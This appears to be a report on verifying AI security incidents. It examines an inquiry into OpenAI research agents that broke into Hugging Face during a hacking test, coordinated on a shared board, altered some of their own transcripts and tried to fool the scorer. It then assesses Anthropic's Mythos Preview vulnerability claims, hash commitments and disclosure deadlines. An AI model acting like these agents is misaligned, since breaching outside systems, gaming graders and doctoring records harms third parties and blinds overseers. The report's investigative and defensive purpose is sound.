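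Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. But the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so.

The investigators also checked how much of the record they had, which neither McKinsey nor Anthropic has done in public. On their first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators estimated that this set held a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI later put the share at roughly 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for any agent that had used the board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts. Some of these overlapped with the earlier set, so the total was about 1,300.

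The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and had a model look for the agent that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 and an agent that was probably responsible for six more. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity. That is slightly optimistic, because with one unmatched message in a sample of 100, the true share from other agents could be about 5%. They also estimated that their transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the activity.

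The larger set changed the findings. The investigators did not understand how organised the agents were, or know that some of the transcripts were unreliable, until the third visit. If OpenAI had kept to the two days it first planned, the published report would have included neither finding.

### How reliable were the transcripts?

The agents had tampered with about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, making them inaccurate in places. All the tampering the investigators found was small in scale.

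OpenAI's report, published the same day, says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs available to its graders or monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. OpenAI doesn't say that they are. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not ask about it.

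The transcripts also had more ordinary faults. Most were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the test environment sometimes reset itself, and none gave the time of each action. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, enough to place a command before the discovery that made it possible.

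A transcript therefore needs corroboration from a record that the agent could not alter. For example, the two companies separately recorded the end of the attack. Hugging Face says that it cut off access on 13 July, and the transcripts for that day show agents finding that their credentials no longer work.

Agreement between two accounts is much weaker evidence when both rely on the same data. OpenAI says the agent found the Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 on 10 July, and Wijk and colleagues say about 9:40. Both times come from OpenAI's records, so the match shows little more than that the two teams read those records the same way. The accounts differ on the number of credentials, with OpenAI counting 14 valid ones and Wijk and colleagues mentioning two. The agent may have found 14 and tried two at first. Hugging Face issued the credentials, so it could settle the question by checking which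 of them worked that morning.

### Solutions or the scorer?

In a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions, "as far as we were able to infer". OpenAI's report also says the agents were looking for solutions.

Wijk and colleagues disagree. They conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, the program that marks the tasks. The agents had little need of answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records of other ExploitGym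 runs, which they expected to find at Hugging Face.

The agents attacked another company to get around that check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include it. Any agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks.

The evidence on motive comes from 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour of 11 July. A model read their reasoning and could assign each agent several motives. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and an interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89, so these counts barely help to separate the two explanations. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives are often hard to tell apart. An agent that searches for a record of an earlier attempt may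 be looking for the answer, the score that attempt received, or both.

Hugging Face's conclusion was reasonable given what it could see. The intruder had downloaded private files belonging to a similar security test, which looks like stealing answers, and Hugging Face could not read the intruder's reasoning. OpenAI could read it, but does not explain why its conclusion differs from the investigators'. The investigators' explanation is more convincing because it accounts for agents that kept going after they already had correct flags. It still depends on what the agents wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The investigators found no agent falsifying its reasoning, but the reasoning could still be incomplete.

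The motive doesn't change the harm Hugging Face suffered, but it affects how to prevent another break-in. Keeping solutions off the internet would deter agents looking for answers, but not agents that already have them and are trying to fool the grader.

### What was wrong with the test

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended vulnerability. They included these unintentionally, because it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

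If 30% of the tasks are impossible by the intended route, that is about 269 tasks, 71 more than the number that no model has solved. Models must then have produced correct flags for at least 71 of these tasks in some other way. Either the creators' estimate is too high or some ExploitGym scores overstate how well models can exploit the flaws they are given.

An impossible task explains why an agent gets stuck, but not why it starts attacking other computers instead of reporting that the task is broken. OpenAI's explanation is that training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In one training task, a model broke into the place that held the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the program, and received a reward. OpenAI also says that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked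 these claims, because the inquiry did not cover training.

### The terms of the inquiry

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, what they were thinking, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed. OpenAI requested the last question and set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, or its plans to prevent a repeat.

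OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

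METR took no payment. OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. They could not have kept this as income, but they needed it to do the work, because people would have taken far more than six days to read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

The investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could review what the model had done, but they could not test whether it would do the same again, or whether it would have left Hugging Face alone if told that nobody was checking its method.

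GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the transcript reading, although it had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had been too harsh. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

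### The critics and the investigators' defence

Critics who discussed the report online mostly praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the terms of the inquiry, especially the dates it covered. The inquiry covered neither the messages agents had been leaving one another since May nor their gaining administrator control over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure in the week after 13 July. One critic argued that the investigators should have demanded the earlier records, because the agents were already coordinating by the first day the inquiry covered, and should have withdrawn if OpenAI refused.

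OpenAI's report supports the point about dates. It says the agents that set up the July board came from a model trained while an earlier board was in use. OpenAI had wiped that board by 7 July, so the investigators could follow the new one from its first message, but they could not find out where the agents had learned the habit.

The critics also argued that nobody in another industry would call a report independent if its subject could edit it, had provided the tools for it, and would decide whether the investigators could return after the next incident. Some were more worried about the use of GPT-5.6 Sol, because an inquiry that relied on one of the models would be most likely to fail if the models were covering for one another. They asked why the investigators had not used another company's model.

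Wijk and colleagues concede some of this in a footnote. METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say this influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions. They also say OpenAI's staff were forthcoming, and OpenAI invited them back twice when its first sets of data proved inadequate.

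There are some grounds for believing the investigators. They contradict OpenAI on the motive and on the state of the transcripts, and they describe the weaknesses of their own report at length. Their account of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July is more reliable than OpenAI's account would be alone. But they did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, response or training, so their report gives no support to OpenAI's claims about those. OpenAI's report mentions the inquiry several times, and a reader could easily think that outsiders had checked the whole document.

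### What an accident board could do

Shortly before the inquiry, METR published a proposal for a more thorough kind of investigation. It asked AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely. The Decoder reports that these researchers would be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain a model without some of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

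The proposal would still depend on a company's consent, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board, a government agency independent of the aviation regulator, investigates plane crashes in the United States under powers granted by Congress. It chooses its own questions, can subpoena documents and testimony, and takes control of the wreckage. Airlines and manufacturers provide experts and can propose findings, but the board writes the analysis. It must generally protect trade secrets, but the law lets it publish them when public safety requires it, after the company has had a chance to comment. OpenAI, by contrast, had the final say over what it considered secret.

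| | Inquiry at OpenAI | METR's proposal | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement | Independent researchers lead or review | The board |
| Access to records | Whatever OpenAI agreed to share | Full transcripts or test environments, staff, training data | Subpoena |
| Access to the model or aircraft | None to the main model | Can run every model involved | Control of the wreckage |
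| Causes in training or design | Outside the scope | Central | Central |
| Time to a full report | 44 days after the attack ended | Weeks or months | Often a year or more |

The NTSB has no power to fine anyone, and US law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to lose by cooperating. A developer that invites researchers in has no such protection, and anything they publish could help someone sue the developer. OpenAI therefore has a reason to want control over the text, which is also why readers should be wary of that control.

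A board has drawbacks too. It relies on manufacturers' engineers to explain complicated aircraft, and it would rely even more on a developer's staff to explain an unreleased model. It is also slow. Other developers running similar tests in August 2026 could learn from the METR and Redwood report within weeks, but a typical NTSB report would not have appeared until 2027. The NTSB does usually publish a short preliminary report in about a month.

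Legal powers would not have solved every problem at OpenAI. The company told the investigators that it could not determine exactly when every action in the transcripts took place with the time and computing power available, and some of the agents had been able to alter parts of their own record. Large airliners have to carry flight recorders, which keep a timed record that the crew cannot easily rewrite. An accident board for AI would need rules about what developers must record and where they must keep it, so that the agents under investigation can't reach it.

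## Can outsiders reproduce or check the result?

The investigators at OpenAI could read what the research model had done, but they could not run it again. Most people who doubt a report of a break-in have neither the records nor the agent, and a break-in is much harder to repeat than a laboratory experiment.

The owner has usually fixed the flaw before outsiders hear of it. McKinsey closed Lilli's open endpoints a week before CodeWall published its post, so a reader who tried the attack on 9 March would have failed whether or not CodeWall's account was accurate. Repeating the attack on a live system may also be a crime, and a disclosure policy that covered the first finder may not cover someone checking the claim. The agent is often private too. CodeWall sells its agent, and Price declined to share the exact prompts. Even the claimant can't replay the attack exactly, because a language model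 normally picks each word partly at random, so two runs from the same instruction can end differently.

### What counts as reproducing a break-in

People use "reproduced" for the flaw, the attack and the agent's unaided performance, but each needs a different test. Suppose the garden shop has repaired its order page but kept the old code. A tester loads the old page on a spare computer, types a database command into the order-number box and gets back the database's version number. This reproduces the flaw in a few minutes and reveals nothing about the customers' records.

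To reproduce the attack, a tester has to get from the public page to the customer table, past the permissions and defences the shop had at the time of the attack. A competent person can do this by following the agent's write-up, so success shows that the records were reachable but not that an AI reached them. To reproduce the agent's unaided performance, the tester has to run the same model more than once, with the same harness and prompts, a similar budget and no help, and count how often it gets in.

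### Rebuilding the target

Anyone can set up their own copy of software that is free to download. Anthropic's researchers did this to test Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026. They put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment on a computer, and let the agent attack it there (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). An outsider can install the same unrepaired version and run the agent's proof of concept. If that version crashes but the repaired one handles the same input, the proof of concept very probably uses the flaw that the repair removed. CyberGym, a test of hacking ability, scores agents this way, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

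Errors in how a program handles memory are the easiest to confirm. Address Sanitizer checks the program's reads and writes and stops the program when it accesses memory outside the space set aside for it. Carlini and colleagues say that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported 112 bugs of this kind in Firefox and that all of them were real. A login page that lets in the wrong person does not trigger a stop like this, because the program does nothing that looks like an error. Carlini and colleagues say they have no similarly near-perfect check for such flaws.

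A working exploit can fail on a replica simply because the replica is configured differently. Carlini and colleagues expect that recompiling the Linux kernel with different settings would break some of their exploits. A replica can also be easier to break into than the real system. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for Firefox flaws, but it ran them against a test program without the browser's sandbox, so none of them demonstrates a break-in to Firefox as people use it.

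Only the owner of a private system such as Lilli has its old code. McKinsey could restore the February version on an isolated network, fill it with 46.5 million fake messages and let CodeWall's agent attack it while an outside firm watched. The test would show whether two hours was plausible and how much data each reply contained, but not which messages the agent read in February.

### Ten runs on a test network

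The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

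AISI gives no margin of error for these counts, but anyone can calculate one. The 95% Wilson interval, a common method for small samples, includes every true success rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error for n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 11% to 60%. If the true rate were 11%, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points, so the observed 30% would be nearly two standard errors too high. If the true rate were 60%, the standard error would be about 15 points, and 30% would be nearly two standard errors too low. For 6 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 31% to 83%.

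The two intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, and any single true rate in that range fits both results reasonably well. These twenty runs therefore don't establish whether the later version is better or the two are equal. If the versions were equally good and nine of the twenty runs were bound to succeed, the later version would get six or more of the nine by luck about 18% of the time. The later version also finished 3 of 10 runs on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, and this favours a real improvement.

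A few failed attempts to repeat an agent's success are weak evidence against the original claim. An agent with a true success rate of 30% fails five runs in a row 17% of the time (0.7^5), and it takes nine straight failures to bring that probability below 5%. The agent also needs the same resources as in the original test. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens a run and found that results were still improving at that limit, so a sceptic who stopped at 10 million would be testing a weaker attacker.

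Luck can also make an agent look far more reliable than it is, if a firm publishes one success and leaves out the failed attempts. An agent that succeeds in only 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20.

AISI's runs come closest to an outside measurement of Mythos Preview's unaided performance, but the conditions were easier than in most real attacks. The agent started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Tests can also be flawed, as ExploitGym was when it included impossible tasks.

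Anyone reproducing a result should also state exactly which version of the model they used. Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 to people relying on results from the early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners had received the stronger version.

### What Anthropic published about Mythos Preview

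On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said the model had found nearly all of them without human steering. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected companies and open-source developers access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could repair their software first.

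Outsiders could inspect very little of this at the time. According to Carlini and colleagues, over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. They described three new flaws in detail and a fourth without naming the program. One of the three, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

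Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg keeps a table recording which slice, or section, of a video frame each block belongs to, and it marks empty entries with the number 65,535. Ordinary frames have only a few slices. An attacker can make a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them numbered 65,535, so the program treats an empty entry as part of the picture. Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily turn this into a working attack.

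The third flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, was much more serious. A function accepted up to 400 bytes from the network and copied them into a space with 96 bytes left, so an attacker could write 304 bytes past the end. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that used this to take complete control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues say that nobody helped after the first request. They add that another company had shown Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with human guidance. That company had reproduced the flaw and the attack, but not the unaided performance Anthropic was claiming.

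The claim of thousands of serious flaws was extrapolated from 198 of the model's reports. Security contractors checked these by hand and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if this rate held for the remaining reports, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. But Anthropic sent the contractors the bugs it had already ranked highest, so the 198 were probably not typical of the rest.

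### What the software's maintainers confirmed

Maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, can confirm a flaw by repairing it or by supporting an entry in the public CVE list. This is good evidence because maintainers have little reason to favor the company that reported the flaw, and anyone can read the repair if the software is open source. But it confirms only that the flaw exists, since the repair looks the same whether a model found the flaw alone, with help or not at all.

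On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives running totals for Mythos Preview and its other models. On 2 November they were as follows.

| Stage | Number | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 | A Claude model reported a flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | One of six outside security firms hired by Anthropic examined it |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | The firm decided the flaw was real |
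| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Includes 3,225 that skipped the outside review |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer replied, without necessarily agreeing |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainer released a repair, as far as Anthropic knows |

By November Anthropic could point to hundreds of repairs, so the claim that its models find real flaws in large numbers no longer depends on its word alone. Its claim of "thousands" still depends mainly on the firms it hired. They judged 94% of the flaws they reviewed to be real, but that figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and ones that the maintainer is unlikely to repair. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. The 629 patches are 12% of the reports, but that share depends on how much time maintainers have as well as on the quality of the reports.

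The dashboard also counts 733 public identifiers, of which 230 are CVE entries and 503 are GitHub advisories. They cover fewer than 733 separate flaws because one finding can have an identifier of each type, and a few have two CVE entries.

By November the outside firms had rated the severity of 1,868 findings and agreed exactly with Claude on 88%, close to the figure in April. But they agreed on only 170 (56%) of the 302 findings that Claude had called critical. They rated 189 findings critical in total, including a few that Claude had rated lower. If the rest followed the same pattern, the firms would count about 630 critical flaws for every thousand that Claude counted. Anthropic says the ratings differ because the firms take account of each project's own rules, which Claude doesn't have.

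Some organisations that used Mythos Preview also reported their results. According to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Because Mozilla maintains Firefox, this is strong evidence that the flaws were real, but it is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview is ten times better than Opus 4.6 at finding them. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, so the partners may have searched much harder.

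The result for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was far less impressive. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than earlier tools. His team had reportedly already searched the code with several AI scanners, so there may have been little left to find.

### What outside teams found with other models

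Outsiders without access to Mythos Preview could test whether other models find the same flaws. This is practical for an open-source program, but the result depends heavily on how much the testers tell the models about where to look.

Carlini and colleagues gave their agent a program and a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." They assigned each copy of the agent a different file, starting with the files the model ranked most promising. Searching OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000, though the run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding that flaw, a sceptic who paid for 100 runs would have a 90% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of finding it would take about 3,000 runs, at a cost of up to $60,000. The odds would probably be much better for a sceptic who knew which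 file to search, as the outside teams did.

The best-known attempt came from AISLE, a start-up whose own AI system finds and repairs flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, isolated the faulty functions and gave them to small, cheap models. All eight that he tried detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Fort argued that the advantage in this kind of work comes from the system around the model, not the model itself.

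The models Fort tested had a much easier task. He gave them one function instead of a whole operating system, and for FreeBSD he included in the prompt that the function handled data from the network and that the length came from the sender. Some prompts included hints such as "consider wraparound behavior". Wraparound, where a number grows so large that the computer treats it as negative, is central to the OpenBSD flaw. Even so, only one of the eight models worked out that flaw in full. Fort acknowledges these limits and calls the results an upper bound on what the models could do in a fully autonomous search.

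The eight-out-of-eight result looked much weaker after a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this test with seven models, most of them three times, and they wrongly called the repaired code vulnerable in 13 of 19 runs. Only one model judged both the flawed and the repaired versions correctly every time.

A model that flags nearly every function will catch the flawed ones, but its flags are nearly worthless. Suppose one function in a hundred has a serious flaw, and a model flags all of those along with 68% of the sound ones, the average rate for Fort's models. Only about 1.5% of the functions it flags would be flawed. This estimate is based on a single function, but it shows why telling a model where to look removes much of the difficulty.

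Vidoc Security, which also sells AI security tools, ran a fairer test, described in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. Vidoc ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 three times each on every flaw. It told the models which file to examine, but they divided the file into chunks themselves and could read the rest of the code. Vidoc also tested a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, and both models found it every time. Neither model got further than a partial result on FFmpeg or on wolfSSL, another cryptography library.

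| | Anthropic with Mythos Preview | AISLE with small models | Vidoc with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The whole program, one file per agent | The faulty function alone | The file containing the flaw |
| Hints about the flaw | None reported | Some | None beyond the choice of file |
| Could run the program | Yes | No | Not stated |
| FreeBSD flaw | Found | 8 of 8 models | Both models, 3 of 3 runs |
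| OpenBSD flaw | Found in about 1,000 runs | 1 of 8 models in full | Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
| Working FreeBSD exploit | Yes | Not attempted | Not attempted |

GPT-5.4 may be able to find the OpenBSD flaw despite its three failures, since a model with a 30% success rate would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. Vidoc doesn't report how many false alarms the models raised elsewhere. Its FreeBSD file had 42 chunks, so a model that flagged most of them would have found the real flaw without being very useful.

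Sceptics cited AISLE's results widely. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI critic Gary Marcus among them, and objects that the small models needed very detailed context. Fort replied in the comments on the LessWrong copy that people were confusing his "toy experiments" with AISLE's real discoveries. He says in *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE searched FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished and found three more flaws, which FreeBSD's security team confirmed. These discoveries support his case better than the small models' results do, because nobody had told AISLE where the flaws were. But they are different flaws from the ones Anthropic found, so they don't reproduce Anthropic's result either.

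The outside tests bear mainly on the claim that the feat was new. With a good system for directing the search, some cheaper and older models could probably have found at least part of what Mythos Preview found. The tests don't contradict Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview worked unaided, and they didn't test its ability to build exploits. Epoch AI also finds it uncertain how much better the model is at discovering flaws for the same money, though it considers the model a clear advance in exploiting them.

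Some companies with access to Mythos Preview also qualified the claims about how well it works alone. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, called the model "extremely powerful" for examining source code but less so for confirming that an exploit works, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). XBOW also found that the model sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings.

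Clean tests of this kind become harder with time because, once a flaw is public, later models may have been trained on descriptions of it. A correct answer may then reflect only memorization. Carlini and colleagues saw this with Mythos Preview, which referred to published instructions when they asked it to exploit some older Linux flaws.

### Proving that a document existed

Anthropic could not publish most of its evidence in April, so it published hashes of the files instead. A hash used this way is called a commitment.

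1. Anthropic writes a report on a flaw and saves it as a file.
2. It runs the file through a public formula, SHA-3, which produces a string of 56 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same string, while changing one comma gives a completely different one.
3. It publishes the string and keeps the file secret.
4. After the maintainer has repaired the flaw, it publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run the file through the formula. If the result matches the string from April, the file existed in April and nobody has changed it since.

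The method relies on two properties of the formula. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the file, so the string doesn't help attackers. It's also impossible in practice to produce two files with the same string, so Anthropic can't write a better report later and pass it off as the original. Carlini and colleagues attribute both properties to "pre-image resistance", but that term covers only the first, and the second is called collision resistance. With the version of SHA-3 they used, finding two matching files would take about 2 to the power of 112 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

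A commitment can still leak a secret that is easy to guess. If the garden shop published the hash of a file containing only its number of customers, a rival could hash every number up to a million in a few seconds and see which one matched. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

The date is only as reliable as the record of when the string appeared. Many people read and copied Anthropic's post in April, so Anthropic can't easily change those strings or their date. Anthropic's dashboard now has a ledger of 7,349 commitments, but Anthropic warns there that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date when it computed or listed the hash. For those entries, a dated copy of the page saved by someone else is better proof than the date in the ledger.

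Even a perfect commitment shows only that a file existed. Carlini and colleagues admit that their files "could be empty". A file could also describe a flaw that isn't there, or an exploit that a person wrote. A dishonest company could commit to a hundred guesses and later open only the correct one. Anthropic's ledger makes this trick easier to notice, because withdrawn commitments stay listed with a label, and readers can count how many commitments Anthropic never opens.

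Commitments would also be useful after a break-in. CodeWall could have published a hash of its agent's full transcript with its post on McKinsey, and McKinsey could have published a hash of its server logs. Neither hash would have revealed anything confidential. If a court or an auditor later obtained the files, it could check whether anyone had edited them after March, but not whether they were accurate to begin with.

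### Proving that an exploit works without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof goes further, because it can show that an exploit works. In such a proof, one party (the prover) convinces another (the verifier) that a statement is true while revealing almost nothing else. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that produces these proofs for flaws in real software. The tool is meant to help finders whose reports a software company ignores, and who otherwise have to choose between keeping quiet and publishing details that attackers could use.

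The prover and the verifier first agree on the exact program and on what counts as a failure, such as writing outside the memory set aside for some data. Cheesecloth translates the program into instructions for a simple imaginary computer, and then into a very large set of equations. A solution to the equations must describe a run in which each step follows correctly from the one before and the agreed failure occurs. Only someone with an input that triggers the failure can solve them all.

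The prover then runs the exploit in private, and the record of that run supplies the solution. The two computers exchange many rounds of messages that test the solution without revealing it or the exploit. A prover with no exploit would almost certainly fail these tests, so passing them shows the verifier that a working exploit exists.

Cuéllar and colleagues tried this on three flaws that were already public, using a machine with 128 processor cores.

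| Program | Steps in the run | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, an error that let strangers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. An ordinary processor can carry out 1.3 million simple steps in about a thousandth of a second, but the proof took about a tenth of a second per step. At that rate, proving a billion steps, roughly a second's work for a server, would take three years and 350 terabytes of data.

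The proofs also needed skilled manual work. Cuéllar and colleagues had to divide FFmpeg into parts before their tool could simplify it. For OpenSSL, they added markers showing which data was secret and where data left the server, and the verifier has to check that those markers make sense. A verifier also learns a little from the proofs, namely an upper limit on the number of steps and, for OpenSSL, something about the types of instruction involved.

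A proof of this kind would cover only the first claim in a headline about a break-in, that the system had a flaw. It can't show that the target was running that version of the program, that anyone attacked it, that an intruder read any data or that an AI was involved. Both sides also need the program's code, which rules out a private system like Lilli unless the owner cooperates. The version that Cuéllar and colleagues tested requires the two sides to exchange messages, so it convinces only the verifier who takes part. Anyone else might suspect that the two sides had staged the exchange.

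Anthropic's claims about open-source software would suit the method better, but proving even a modest one could take weeks. The FFmpeg flaw that Mythos Preview found requires a frame with 65,536 slices. If FFmpeg needed 1,000 steps to process each slice, the run would have about 65 million steps. At the speed Cuéllar and colleagues achieved with FFmpeg, the proof would take about 47 days, and the maintainers might well have fixed the flaw by then.

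## How should a flaw found by an agent be disclosed?

Most people who find a flaw can get it repaired without cryptography. They usually tell the owner privately, agree on a publication date, and publish the details once a fix is released or the date has passed. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. It works as long as people can read reports as fast as they arrive and attackers are unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Agents have made both conditions less reliable.

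### From secrecy to deadlines

In the 1980s, someone who found a software flaw could do little but tell the maker and wait. DARPA, the US defence research agency, founded CERT/CC in 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers. CERT/CC passed reports to makers and kept the details private until there was a fix. Customers didn't know about the flaws, so makers had little reason to hurry.

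In 1993 researchers began publishing full details of security flaws on a mailing list called Bugtraq, often with working exploits. Full disclosure embarrassed vendors into acting and let administrators protect their own machines, but attackers could read the list too.

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and setting a deadline for making it public. Since 2000, CERT/CC has normally published flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker has fixed them. Many people still call the practice "responsible disclosure", a term Microsoft dropped in 2010 because it implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible.

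A report usually goes through these steps:

1. The finder confirms the flaw and writes a report that lets someone else reproduce it.
2. The finder sends the report privately to the owner's security contact. If nobody answers, or the flaw affects many companies' products, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in.
3. The owner acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw and decides how urgent it is.
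4. The owner writes and tests a repair.
5. The owner releases the repair with an advisory, a notice telling users what is affected and what to do.
6. Users install the repair, and the finder publishes the technical details.

Two international standards describe the owner's role. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the investigation and repair in between. Neither sets a deadline, so finders choose their own.

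The best-known deadline belongs to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies'. It set a 90-day deadline in 2014. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reports that it added a 14-day grace period after publishing unfixed flaws in Apple's and Microsoft's products. From 2021, under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, an owner that met the deadline got 30 more days for users to install the repair. On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced this with a fixed number of days from the report, regardless of when the repair comes out. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives the new schedule. The table shows when the details of a flaw would become public under each policy.

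| Owner releases a repair on | Old 90+30 rule | 90 days (now) | 60 days (from 2 February 2027) | 30 days (from 3 January 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the repair |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the repair | Day 30, before the repair |
| Day 100 | Day 120, with a grace period | Day 90, before the repair | Day 60, before the repair | Day 30, before the repair |

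Until February, an owner that repairs a flaw in under 60 days has longer before the details are published than it had under the old rule, and only slower owners have less time.

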